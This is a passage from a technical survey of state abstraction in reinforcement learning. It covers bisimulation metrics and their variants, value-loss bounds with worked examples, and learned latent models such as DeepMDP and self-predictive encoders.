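The first inequality holds because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. The second follows from Monge–Kantorovich duality. By assumption, $V_n$ has Lipschitz constant 1 under $d_n$, so its averages under the two next-state distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them. Letting $n \to \infty$ gives $|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t)$.

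This inequality is uninformative in the two-state example, where both states have an optimal value of 10 but are 0.5 apart. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) uses the same example with a larger reward difference to argue that the metric is too pessimistic, since two states with equal optimal values can be arbitrarily far apart. This criticism is fair if the goal is to predict $V^*$, but an agent that merges $x_1$ and $x_2$ loses reward, and comparing their optimal values would not reveal that loss.

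The metric detects the difference because it compares the states one action at a time. Applying the duality step to a single action gives a stronger result:

$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)|\le d(s,t)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Merged states at most $D$ apart therefore satisfy the optimal-Q criterion with tolerance $D$. By the bounds for that criterion, the value error is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$, and the lifted policy's value is at most $2D/(1-\gamma)^2$ below optimal.

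Ferns and colleagues bound the value error for groups built around seed states. If every member lies within $\varepsilon$ of its seed, two members can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the abstract value differs from the true one by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They also prove a sharper bound, which replaces the largest distance within a group with the average distance from a state to the members of its group. For $x_2$ this average is 0.25, since $x_2$ is at distance 0 from itself and 0.5 from $x_1$. The sharper bound is then 2.5, and the actual error is 0.25.

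With $D=0.5$, the bound on the loss is 100, ten times the largest possible loss. The optimal-Q bound with the true tolerance of 0.05 was 10, so using the distance loosens the bound by another factor of ten here.

Ferns and colleagues tested the bound on the value error in a five-by-five grid. They computed all pairwise distances, grew clusters of increasing radius, and solved each reduced problem. The bound rose with the radius much as the true error did, but it became looser as $\gamma$ increased. They also tried a simplified distance that treats any two next states that are not bisimilar as completely different. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but as the allowed radius grew, the clustering switched abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything. The altered grid of 300 cells suggests why. No two of its cells are exactly bisimilar, so the simplified distance puts neighbours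 in a column 9 apart on the 0-to-10 scale, while the full metric puts them at most 0.01 apart.

### Comparing a problem with its own abstraction

The definition works just as well when $s$ belongs to one MDP and $t$ to another. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* uses the rewards and transitions of the first problem for $s$ and those of the second for $t$:

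$$d_{12}(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|R_1(s,a)-R_2(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_{d_{12}}\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),P_2(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

The same induction gives $|V_1^*(s)-V_2^*(t)|\le d_{12}(s,t)$. The paper also proves a triangle inequality across MDPs, so the distance from a state in one MDP to a state in another is at most the sum of the distances through any state in a third.

This makes it possible to measure how far an abstract problem is from the ground problem it came from. Suppose each group has a representative, and the abstract problem copies the representative's rewards and transitions instead of averaging over the group. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance from a ground state to its representative, and $\sigma$ the largest distance from a ground state to its counterpart in the abstract problem. A representative has the same rewards and transitions in both problems, so it can differ from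 its counterpart only through later states, and the distance between them is at most $\gamma\sigma$. By the triangle inequality, any other state is at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\sigma$ from its counterpart. Therefore $\sigma\le\varepsilon+\gamma\sigma$, and

$$|V^*(s)-\bar V^*(\phi(s))|\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last expression is half the older bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ because the abstract problem copies a representative of each group instead of averaging over the group. Copying compares a state only with a representative at most $\varepsilon$ away, whereas averaging compares it with members of its group up to $2\varepsilon$ away. Using $\sigma$ can tighten the bound further, because $\sigma$ can be well below $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

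The paper's theorem on policy transfer turns $\sigma$ into a limit on the loss. If an agent takes an optimal policy from one MDP and uses it in another, it loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between a state and the state whose action it copies. With the abstract problem as the source, the lifted policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\sigma}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

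In the two-state example with $x_1$ as the representative, $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. The value error is at most 0.5 and is actually 0, because both states have a value of 10 in the abstract problem and in the original one. The bound on the loss is 100 from $\varepsilon$ and 10 from $\sigma$, so it is still vacuous. The actual loss from $x_2$ is 0.5.

### The cost of exact distances

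One update of the metric requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states and every action, which is $|S|^2|A|$ of them. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, put the worst-case cost of each at about $|S|^3\log|S|$ steps, so one update costs about $|S|^5|A|\log|S|$. (Ferns and colleagues had estimated one factor of $|S|$ less.)

With 1,000 states and four actions, each update requires solving four million transport problems, each taking on the order of a billion steps. One round of value iteration on the same MDP takes about four million steps. Both methods shrink their errors by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, so they need similar numbers of rounds, and finding out exactly which states to merge takes about a billion times as much computation as solving the problem without merging any. Kemertas and Jepson likewise note that computing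 the metric first need not be faster than solving the ground problem directly. Computing the distances is worthwhile only if they can be reused, or approximated with far less computation.

Estimating the distances from data also takes many samples. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* gives a closed-form formula for a sufficient number. For an MDP with 20 states and $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives about 24 million samples per state-action pair to keep the error at or below 0.5 with 95% probability.

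Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation. If each action leads to a single next state, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states, so there is no transport problem to solve. Castro uses this in an algorithm that learns from samples. It starts with all distances at zero, then repeatedly draws two states and an action and computes the reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the current distance between the next states. If the result is larger than the stored distance for the two states, the algorithm stores the result instead. The stored distances never exceed the true ones, and they converge to them if the algorithm keeps drawing every pair of states with every action.

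For random transitions, Kemertas and Jepson use Sinkhorn distances, which allow only transport plans that spread the mass out. This makes a good plan quicker to find, in roughly $|S|^2\log|S|$ steps, and easy to compute in parallel. The resulting distance is too large because it is a minimum over fewer plans. Kemertas and Jepson prove that the update still has exactly one solution and that the bounds on the value error still hold. However, the larger distances make the abstraction finer, since fewer states lie within a given $\varepsilon$ of one another.

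*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) proves that a bisimulation metric is itself an optimal-transport distance between whole random processes. It uses this result to derive Sinkhorn Value Iteration, an algorithm with guarantees, and tests the algorithm on Markov chains.

### Matching actions with different names

The metric compares action $a$ in one state with action $a$ in the other, so it separates mirror images. Lax bisimulation removes this restriction. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, first define a distance between state-action pairs,

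$$\Delta_d\big((s,a),(t,b)\big)=|R(s,a)-R(t,b)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,b)\big),$$

and then pair each action with its closest match in the other state:

$$d_{\text{lax}}(s,t)=\max\Big\{\max_a\min_b\Delta_{d_{\text{lax}}}\big((s,a),(t,b)\big),\;\max_b\min_a\Delta_{d_{\text{lax}}}\big((s,a),(t,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

Under the lax bisimulation metric $d_{\text{lax}}$, two states are close if each action in either one has a near equivalent in the other. The distance is zero exactly when some MDP homomorphism merges the states. It is never larger than the original bisimulation metric, and it still bounds the difference in optimal values. The best action in $s$ has a match in $t$ that is at most $d_{\text{lax}}(s,t)$ worse, and $t$ is worth at least as much as that match.

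In the two-state example, $a$ in $x_1$ matches $b$ in $x_2$, so the lax distance is 0. As with homomorphisms, the agent benefits only if it translates the action names when it lifts the policy.

Taylor and colleagues tried the lax metric on a cross-shaped environment with a rewarding centre and four arms of six cells, where moves succeeded 80% of the time. For groups of radius $\varepsilon$, the lax metric's bound on the value error is $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, twice that of the original metric, so they halved its radius to make the comparison fair. The lax metric still quickly reduced the 25 states to six or seven, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. The original metric first merged neighbouring cells, which can behave quite differently.

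The paper states that the same limit also covers the gap between any abstract policy's predicted value and the value of its lifted version, but this is false in general. Suppose states $s$ and $t$ give no reward and lead to $y_1$ and $y_2$ respectively. In both $y_1$ and $y_2$, action $a$ gives reward 1, action $b$ gives 0, and the episode then ends. An abstraction that merges $s$ with $t$ but keeps $y_1$ and $y_2$ apart has zero distance within each group, so the claimed limit is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that takes $a$ in $y_1$ and $b$ in $y_2$ earns 0.9 from $s$ and 0 from $t$, while the abstract problem, with $s$ and $t$ weighted equally, predicts 0.45 for both. The optimal-Q bound still limits the loss of the optimal abstract policy. If the renaming is one-to-one and every member lies within $\varepsilon$ of its representative, the lifted version of that policy loses at most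 $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

### Comparing states under one policy

The same two copies have equal optimal values but unequal values under a policy that treats them differently. More generally, *MICo* points out that the original metric does not bound differences in $V^\pi$ for an arbitrary policy $\pi$. This matters in practice because a learning agent mostly follows and evaluates suboptimal policies.

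Castro's remedy is to compare states only under the actions that a given policy takes. Write $R^\pi(s)$ and $P^\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ for the policy's expected reward and next-state distribution in $s$. The policy-specific metric is the solution of

$$d_\pi(s,t)=|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,W_{d_\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid s),P^\pi(\cdot\mid t)\big).$$

The metric $d_\pi$ has no maximum over actions, which cuts the number of transport problems by a factor of $|A|$. Actions the policy never takes no longer affect the distance, even if they would make the states look very different. The distance also doesn't depend on how the actions are named. Castro proves that $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\le d_\pi(s,t)$ by the same induction as before.

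Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, add a bound for merged states. If members of a group are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart under $d_\pi$, averaging the policy's rewards and transitions over each group gives a value within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^\pi$. They also consider distances that discount the future by a factor $c$ smaller than $\gamma$, which gives distant rewards less weight. The difference in values can then exceed the distance, by up to

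$$\frac{2(\gamma-c)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.9$ this is 180, although values can differ by at most 100, so the guarantee disappears.

A policy-specific metric also changes whenever the policy does. Kemertas and Jepson prove that if turning one policy into another moves at most $\tau$ of the probability between actions in any state, their metrics differ by at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is $200\,\tau$, so a 5% shift in a single state is enough to raise it to 10, the top of the metric's scale, where it no longer limits the change.

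### Replacing the transport plan with independent draws

*MICo*, short for "matching under independent couplings", keeps the policy but drops the search for the cheapest plan. It draws one next state from each state and averages the distance between them:

$$U^\pi(s,t)=|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;t'\sim P^\pi(\cdot\mid t)}\big[U^\pi(s',t')\big].$$

The two draws are independent. In the sand example, this means sending each grain to a random place in the new arrangement, wherever it started. Of the 70% of the sand on the left, 60% moves right, and of the 30% on the right, 40% moves left. The total cost is $(0.42+0.12)\times2=1.08$, compared with 0.6 for the cheapest plan.

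Each update of the distance takes on the order of $|S|^4$ steps. Compared with the original metric, this saves a factor of $|S|$ by avoiding the transport problem and a factor of $|A|$ by not comparing every action. The equation for $U^\pi$ has the same form as the one for $V^\pi$, in a larger MDP whose states are pairs of ground states and whose reward is the difference between their rewards. An agent can therefore learn $U^\pi$ by temporal-difference learning from pairs of observed transitions. The paper proves that this converges when the reward depends only on the state. By contrast, estimates of the original metric from sampled transitions are generally biased.

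A side effect of this saving is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. The paper gives an example with one action and two states. State $x$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, while $y$ gives no reward and always leads back to itself. With $\gamma=0.9$, the distance between $x$ and $y$ is 1.82, which equals the difference between their values. But $x$ is at distance 1.06 from itself, because two independent transitions from $x$ often lead to different states. Two exact copies of $x$ would also be 1.06 apart, so an abstraction with a small tolerance would not merge them.

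The bound $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\le U^\pi(s,t)$ still holds, since a larger distance is still an upper limit. It fails for a corrected version, which subtracts half of each state's distance to itself so that identical states are at distance zero. In the example, the corrected distance between $x$ and $y$ is 1.29, less than their difference in value of 1.82. On random MDPs, the corrected distance exceeded the difference in values on average, and was closer to that difference than either $U^\pi$ or the policy-specific metric. This matters for neural encoders because the agents in the paper train theirs so that the angle between two vectors matches the corrected distance.

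Kemertas and Jepson show that *MICo* is the extreme case of their Sinkhorn distances, where the restriction on transport plans leaves only the independent plan. In their experiments, stronger restrictions hardly affected how fast the policy improved, but produced more groups of states for the same $\varepsilon$.

### Zero distance between states that need opposite actions

The loss can be as large as possible even when the policy-specific distance is zero. In the two-state example with $\delta=1$, $a$ gives a reward of 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, and $b$ gives the reverse. With $\gamma=0.9$, the distances between the two states are as follows.

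| Distance | $d(x_1,x_2)$ | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric | 10 | Differences in $V^*$, and in $Q^*$ for each action |
| Lax bisimulation | 0 | Differences in $V^*$, and in $Q^*$ for matched actions |
| Policy-specific, optimal policy | 0 | Differences in the optimal policy's value |
| Policy-specific, always $a$ | 10 | Differences in the value of always taking $a$ |
| *MICo*, optimal policy | 0 | Differences in the optimal policy's value |

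The optimal policy earns 1 at every step in both states, so the states behave the same under it and both policy-specific distances are zero. If an abstraction merges them with equal weights, each action has an average reward of 0.5, and the optimal value in the abstract problem is 5, while the true optimal value is 10. A policy that always picks $a$ earns 10 from $x_1$ and nothing from $x_2$, where its loss of 10 is the largest possible.

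All the theorems hold here. The bound of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong concerns a model that averages the optimal policy's rewards, which are 1 in both states, and this model correctly predicts a value of 10. But it averages the reward for $a$ in $x_1$ with the reward for $b$ in $x_2$, and no policy that depends only on the merged state can take $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. The distance guarantees that an agent can predict the policy's value after merging, but not that it can still carry out the policy. The original metric avoids the problem because it bounds $Q^*$ for each action separately.

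An agent that updates its abstraction along with its policy could keep merging and separating the same states. Under the optimal policy the distance is 0, so the agent merges the states and might settle on always taking $a$. Under that policy the distance is 10, so the agent separates them and learns the optimal policy again.

Kemertas and Jepson obtain a bound on suboptimality from a policy-specific metric by using the groups only to evaluate the policy. Their procedure repeats four steps:

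1. Compute the metric for the current policy, using $n$ updates.
2. Group states that are close under it.
3. Evaluate the current policy on the groups.
4. Choose a better action in each ground state by looking one step ahead with the group values.

In the example, an agent that starts by choosing actions with a coin toss earns 0.5 per step on average in both states, so it merges them and assigns them a value of 5. Looking ahead from $x_2$, it compares $0+0.9\times5$ for $a$ with $1+0.9\times5$ for $b$, and picks $b$. One round yields the optimal policy, even though the abstraction keeps the states merged. Like Van Roy's agent, it must know the rewards and transitions of its current ground state.

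If the policies converge and the lookahead is exact, the final loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(2\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and perfectly tight groups, it takes 78 updates per round to bring this down to 0.5. If the policies keep oscillating, the limit is larger by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

To damp the oscillation, Kemertas and Jepson also analysed a version that moves only part of the way to the new policy in each round and starts from the previous metric. They tested it on problems with 200 states that form 20 groups of exactly equivalent states. The algorithm found the 20 groups with partial steps, but the grouping kept changing with full steps. Performance was in a similar range either way, though it fluctuated more with larger steps. At the grouping radius of 0.1 used in one of these problems, the limit on the loss of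 oscillating policies is more than 360, although no policy can lose more than 10.

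## Learning a latent model that predicts rewards and next states

Computing a bisimulation distance for every pair of screen images is infeasible, so Gelada and colleagues' DeepMDP instead trains an encoder $\phi$ together with two networks that take its output. The reward model $\bar R$ predicts the reward of an action from the encoded state, and the transition model $\bar P$ predicts the distribution of the next encoded state. Together they define a latent decision problem whose states are vectors. An agent can plan in this problem, or it can use the models only to help train the encoder and feed the vectors to an ordinary value network.

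### Two losses and a bound

The training reduces two prediction errors, called losses:

$$L_R=\max_{s,a}\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\max_{s,a}W\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here $\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the encoded next state $\phi(s')$, where $s'$ is drawn from the ground problem. The Wasserstein distance $W$ uses the distance between vectors in the latent space. Neither loss involves optimal values, so training can start before the agent has solved the ground problem.

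The bound also needs two Lipschitz constants. $K_R$ limits how fast the predicted reward changes as the vector changes. $K_P$ limits how far one step can stretch distances, so two vectors at distance 1 lead to distributions over next vectors at most $K_P$ apart. If $K_P<1/\gamma$, an agent that solves the latent problem and uses the lifted policy loses at most

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2L_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma K_R L_P}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K_P)}$$

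from any ground state $s$.

The proof first shows that the latent optimal value has Lipschitz constant at most $K_V=K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. Value iteration starts from zero, and if the $n$-step value has Lipschitz constant $K_n$, the $(n+1)$-step value has Lipschitz constant at most $K_R+\gamma K_P K_n$. Because $\gamma K_P<1$, these constants never exceed $K_V$, so the same bound holds for the optimal value, which is the limit of the iteration.

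The rest follows the proof of the simulation lemma, except that Monge–Kantorovich duality now limits the effect of a wrong transition on the expected latent value to $K_V L_P$. The largest difference $D$ between $Q^*(s,a)$ and its latent prediction therefore satisfies

$$D\;\le\;L_R+\gamma K_V L_P+\gamma D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\;\le\;\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same bound holds for the gap between the latent value and the lifted policy's value, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

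Gelada and colleagues describe the condition on $K_P$ as relatively strong. With $\gamma=0.99$, one step may increase the distance between two vectors by no more than 1%. In Pong, a slight difference in the position of the paddle can decide whether the ball is returned or the point is lost, so an encoder that gives two such frames nearby vectors will probably violate the condition. The bound also becomes much looser before $K_P$ reaches the limit. With $\gamma=0.9$, raising $K_P$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $K_V$ from $10\,K_R$ to $100\,K_R$. The condition is unnecessary when every episode ends after a finite time.

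Measuring the transition error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, also avoids this problem. The bound then depends on the largest possible latent value instead of the steepness, and bounded rewards are enough to limit that value. But total variation ignores how close two outcomes are, so when the model predicts a single next vector, a slightly wrong prediction counts as much as a very wrong one.

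A small $L_P$ means little on its own, because it depends on the scale of the latent space. If the encoder shrinks all its vectors by a factor of ten and both models adjust, $L_P$ falls by a factor of ten, $K_R$ rises by the same factor, and the bound doesn't change. In their experiments, Gelada and colleagues add a gradient penalty, a training term that discourages steep networks and therefore discourages this shrinking.

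### How tight the bound is on small examples

In the two-state example, suppose the encoder sends $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the same vector. The best reward prediction for either action is then 0.975, so $L_R=0.025$. Every action leads back to the same vector, so $L_P=0$. The bound is $2\times0.025/0.1=0.5$, which equals the value the lifted policy loses when it starts from $x_2$.

Like Ravindran and Barto's bound, which also gives 0.5, this bound is tight here because it compares each state with the averaged model instead of with the other state. The doubling at the end of the proof doesn't loosen the bound, because the latent value of $x_2$ lies halfway between the optimal value and the lifted policy's value, and both gaps are as large as the proof allows.

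Similar results hold for two earlier examples, the altered grid of 300 cells merged into its three columns and the three-state problem with its two poor states merged. The three-state problem has only one action, so the relevant quantity is the value error. If its merged state and good state are at distance 1 in the latent space, then $K_R=1$, $K_P=0.9995$ and $L_P=0.0005$. All figures use $\gamma=0.9$ and averaged models.

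| Example | Latent-model bound | Bound of Ali Taïga and colleagues | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example, loss | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Altered grid, loss | 0.02 | 0.56 | at most 0.009 |
| Three-state problem, value error | 0.045 | 0.19 | 0.045 |

These cases are favourable because the models are as good as the merging allows and the largest errors can be computed by hand. The largest errors of a network trained on images can't be computed this way, because nobody can check every state and action.

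The two losses also limit how much the encoder can confuse states that behave differently. In the scaling used here for the bisimulation metric $d$, Gelada and colleagues prove that

$$d(s,t)\;\le\;K_V\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\|+\frac{2\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the merged pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, the right-hand side is 0.5, which is again exact. When both losses are near zero, states with nearby vectors behave alike. But an encoder can give two exact copies of a state very different vectors without raising either loss, so low losses do not show that the encoder has simplified the problem.

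### Why the model has to predict rewards

Without the reward loss, a useless encoder can minimize the training objective. If $\phi$ maps every observation to the same vector, the transition model predicts the next vector perfectly and $L_P=0$. This is called representation collapse. The reward loss rules it out whenever rewards differ between states. In the two-state example with $\delta=1$, where each action earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, merging the states gives $L_R=0.5$. The bound is then 10, which is also the value the agent actually loses from $x_2$ if it always takes $a$.

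Gelada and colleagues observed a trade-off between the two losses in DonutWorld, a simple environment they designed. An agent moves around a ring-shaped track, and its reward is the angle it covers clockwise. It observes 32 by 32 greyscale images, although two coordinates fully describe its position. They trained a model with a two-dimensional latent space for 30,000 steps on uniformly sampled states and actions.

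Early in training, the transition loss quickly drove the vectors towards zero. This made them easy to predict, but they carried no information, so the reward loss stayed high. A few thousand steps later, the encoder moved away from this solution because the large fall in the reward loss outweighed the small transition loss.

The final vectors matched the agent's true position. An autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, produced less meaningful vectors even when its reconstructions were almost perfect. In a version with four identical tracks, which the agent cannot move between, the DeepMDP gave corresponding positions nearly the same vector. The losses do not require this merging, so the limit of two dimensions may have helped by leaving little room to record which track the agent was on.

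### The Atari experiments

Gelada and colleagues then added the two losses to C51, an agent that learns the probability distribution of its future return instead of only the average. The value estimates and the latent model shared one encoder. To avoid computing Wasserstein distances, they assumed that transitions were deterministic, so the transition loss was the distance between the predicted and the actual next vector.

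They ran both agents on 60 Atari games with three seeds each. In their table of best average scores, the extra losses raised the score in 44 games, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in two. The size of the effect varied widely. The score rose from 2,926 to 11,846 in Wizard of Wor but fell from 73,943 to 37,854 in Elevator Action. Three seeds are few for Atari, and using the best score from a whole run favours agents whose scores fluctuate, so the results for individual games are weak evidence, though the overall pattern is stronger.

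The transition model's design mattered a great deal. A single convolutional layer, which keeps the spatial layout of the image, worked better than one or two fully connected layers. The transition loss, which trains the model to predict the next vector, also worked better than losses for reconstructing the current screen, predicting the next screen, or predicting the value network's outputs at the next step. The two screen-based losses may have done worse because they make the encoder store details irrelevant to the game.

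Two further tests complicate the theoretical account of these losses. The transition loss alone performed as well as both losses together, and in Seaquest the reward loss alone caused performance to crash. When the encoder learned only from the two losses, and not from the value network, its vectors collapsed to zero, even with larger batches. The agent then needed an additional loss for reconstructing the screen just to match an agent with a random, untrained encoder. So on Atari, C51's own value learning prevented the collapse.

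### Values can stand in for rewards

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, proved a result that fits the finding about the transition loss. They call an encoder self-predictive if the current vector and the action determine both the expected reward and the distribution of the next vector. For an MDP, this is the same-model criterion. They showed that an encoder has this property if it predicts the next vector's distribution exactly and a value network on top of it computes $Q^*$ exactly. Nobody needs to train a reward model, because the value network already contains one:

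$$\bar R(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big].$$

This is the equation for $Q^*$ solved for the reward. In the two-state example, merging $x_1$ and $x_2$ makes the next vector perfectly predictable, but then no value network can output 10 for action $a$ in one state and 9.95 in the other. The condition on $Q^*$ therefore prevents this merge.

The theorem assumes perfect predictions. If the latent transitions are exact but the Q-values are off by up to $\eta$, the rewards from the formula are off by at most $(1+\gamma)\eta$, and the DeepMDP bound on the loss is $38\,\eta$ with $\gamma=0.9$. But an agent that picks the action with the highest of those Q-values already loses at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)=20\,\eta$. Predicting the next vector therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, and its benefit must come from helping the agent learn accurate values sooner.

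Ni and colleagues also explain a common trick against collapse. The encoder produces both the transition model's input and its target, so training can reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Many agents block this with a stop-gradient, which treats the target as constant during each update. The target then comes from a copy of the encoder, which may lag behind the original.

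The effect can be derived for linear models. Let $x$ be the observation, $z=\phi^\top x$ its encoding and $e$ the prediction error. Suppose the transition model is always the best linear fit for the current encoder. Its errors are then uncorrelated with its inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[z\,e^\top]=0$. The encoder's update is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[x\,e^\top]$ times a matrix from the transition model, so multiplying the update on the left by $\phi^\top$ gives zero. The matrix $\phi^\top\phi$ therefore never changes, and an encoder that starts with linearly independent output dimensions keeps them. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and no value learning, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold beyond the linear case.

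Random transitions create a further problem. Suppose an action leads to vectors $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability. The best single prediction is their average, 0, which still has a squared error of 1. Without a stop-gradient, training can lower this error by pulling the two vectors together, even if one outcome is much better than the other. With a stop-gradient, training can settle only where the model correctly predicts the average next vector, which is still a weaker condition than predicting the distribution.

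In their experiments, Ni and colleagues added only the loss on the next vector to standard agents. These results are from 2024.

- On simulated walking robots, with 12 seeds and 500,000 steps, the loss made learning much more efficient on every task except Humanoid. Without a stop-gradient, the 50-dimensional encodings collapsed to a few dimensions and returns fell.
- When they added between 16 and 256 inputs of pure noise, agents that predicted the next vector coped better than agents that predicted the next observation. With 128 noise inputs, every method did badly on the Ant robot.
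- On 20 small grid puzzles with a limited view and a reward only at the end, predicting the next observation worked best. Predicting the next vector came second and beat an agent with neither loss.

Experiments on the grid puzzles also tested the theorem directly. Training the encoder on next vectors and values together worked much better than training it separately on next vectors and rewards. None of these tasks used pixel images.

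### Abstractions learned without rewards

An agent may have no reward to learn from, for instance if it explores before it has a task. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) aim to preserve the Markov property, which doesn't depend on the task. They require the current abstract state to give as much information about the underlying ground state as the whole history of abstract states and actions does.

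Merging states easily destroys the Markov property. In one example, there are two end states, each with its own neighbour, and the abstraction merges the two neighbours. One action takes the agent from an end state to its neighbour, and another takes it back. If the agent acts at random, the averaged model gives the second action a 50% chance of leading from the merged state to the left end. But an agent that has just arrived from the left is certain to return there if it takes that action, so the history contains information that the merged state has lost.

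Allen and colleagues prove that two conditions together preserve the Markov property for every policy that acts alike in merged states. The inverse-model condition requires two consecutive abstract states to reveal as much about the action between them as the ground states do. This condition isn't enough by itself, because the example satisfies it but isn't Markov. The density-ratio condition requires that knowing the current abstract state raise or lower the probability of the next abstract state by the same factor as that of the next ground state.

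Training turns these conditions into two tasks. One network predicts the action from two consecutive vectors. Another classifies pairs of vectors as consecutive or drawn from shuffled data. A constant encoder fails at both tasks, so the vectors cannot collapse. Neither task requires a reward or a forward model.

However, these conditions ignore reward. In the two-state example with $\delta=1$, no action moves the agent, so the history of merged states and actions gives no information about whether it is in $x_1$ or $x_2$, and merging them satisfies both conditions. The abstraction is Markov, but the lifted policy can still lose 10 out of a possible 10. Allen and colleagues do not prove a bound on lost reward.

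Their training loss is stricter than the theorem requires, which happens to help here. Since $x_1$ never follows $x_2$, giving them separate vectors makes it easier to recognise shuffled pairs. In DonutWorld with four tracks, this strictness would be a drawback. Consecutive images always show the same track, so the loss encourages the encoder to record the track, although it affects neither the rewards nor the best action.

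Allen and colleagues first tested the method on a six-by-six grid that the agent saw only as noisy images. They trained the encoder on random exploration without rewards, froze it, and then trained an agent on its output. Over 300 seeds, this agent learned as well as one given its true coordinates. An encoder trained only to predict actions did equally well, so this test doesn't show that the density-ratio task is needed. On image-based control tasks with ten seeds, adding the method's losses to a strong agent of the time sped up learning in four domains and slowed it in one. The method also compared favourably with DeepMDP.

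### When the agent cannot see the whole state

So far, each observation has contained the full ground state. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and compress the agent's history of observations and actions instead. An information state is a summary of the history that is enough to predict the expected reward and the distribution of the next summary. For example, if a machine's condition can be seen only by inspecting it, the information state can consist of the condition at the last inspection and the time since.

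The summary does not have to predict the next observation. Suppose the agent observes a state with two parts that evolve separately, and only one affects the reward. That part alone is an information state, although it cannot be used to predict the other part.

A summary can also be very short. In the two-state example, remembering the first reward is enough to identify the state, so an agent that starts with $a$ loses 0.05 from $x_2$ instead of 0.5.

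An approximate information state allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in the reward and $\delta$ in the distribution of the next summary. If the policy is optimal for the approximate model, the loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,K_V}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is a Wasserstein distance and $K_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's optimal value. With $K_V=K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$, this is the DeepMDP bound, now for histories. The proof is also the same induction with histories in place of states.

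Subramanian and colleagues note that their version of the bound for differences in probability improves on the 2016 bound of Abel and colleagues by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same gain that Ali Taïga and colleagues had made. They also give a tighter form that replaces $\delta K_V$ with the actual error in the expected value of the next summary. A transition model can therefore predict the wrong vectors without increasing this bound, as long as the value function gives those vectors the right values.

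### What recent latent world models learn and prove

Many current agents learn a latent model and plan in it or train a policy inside it. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) describes the main designs. Dreamer learns latent transitions and rewards, then trains its policy entirely on imagined sequences of latent vectors. MuZero trains its latent model to predict rewards and values well enough for planning. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats MuZero and its successor EfficientZero as evidence that a model can support good control while discarding most of what the agent observes. EfficientZero is a less clear case, because Ni and colleagues list it among the agents that also learn to predict the next latent vector.

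*VPFlow* (2026) takes this idea further for an agent that learns to reach goals from stored data. Its transition model must produce vectors with the right predicted value, even if they don't match the encodings of the actual next states. The paper compares this model with one trained to predict the next vector, using a simulated four-legged robot that navigates a maze from images. Over 16 steps, the value-based model had much larger errors in its vectors but smaller errors in value, and the robot using it reached its goal.

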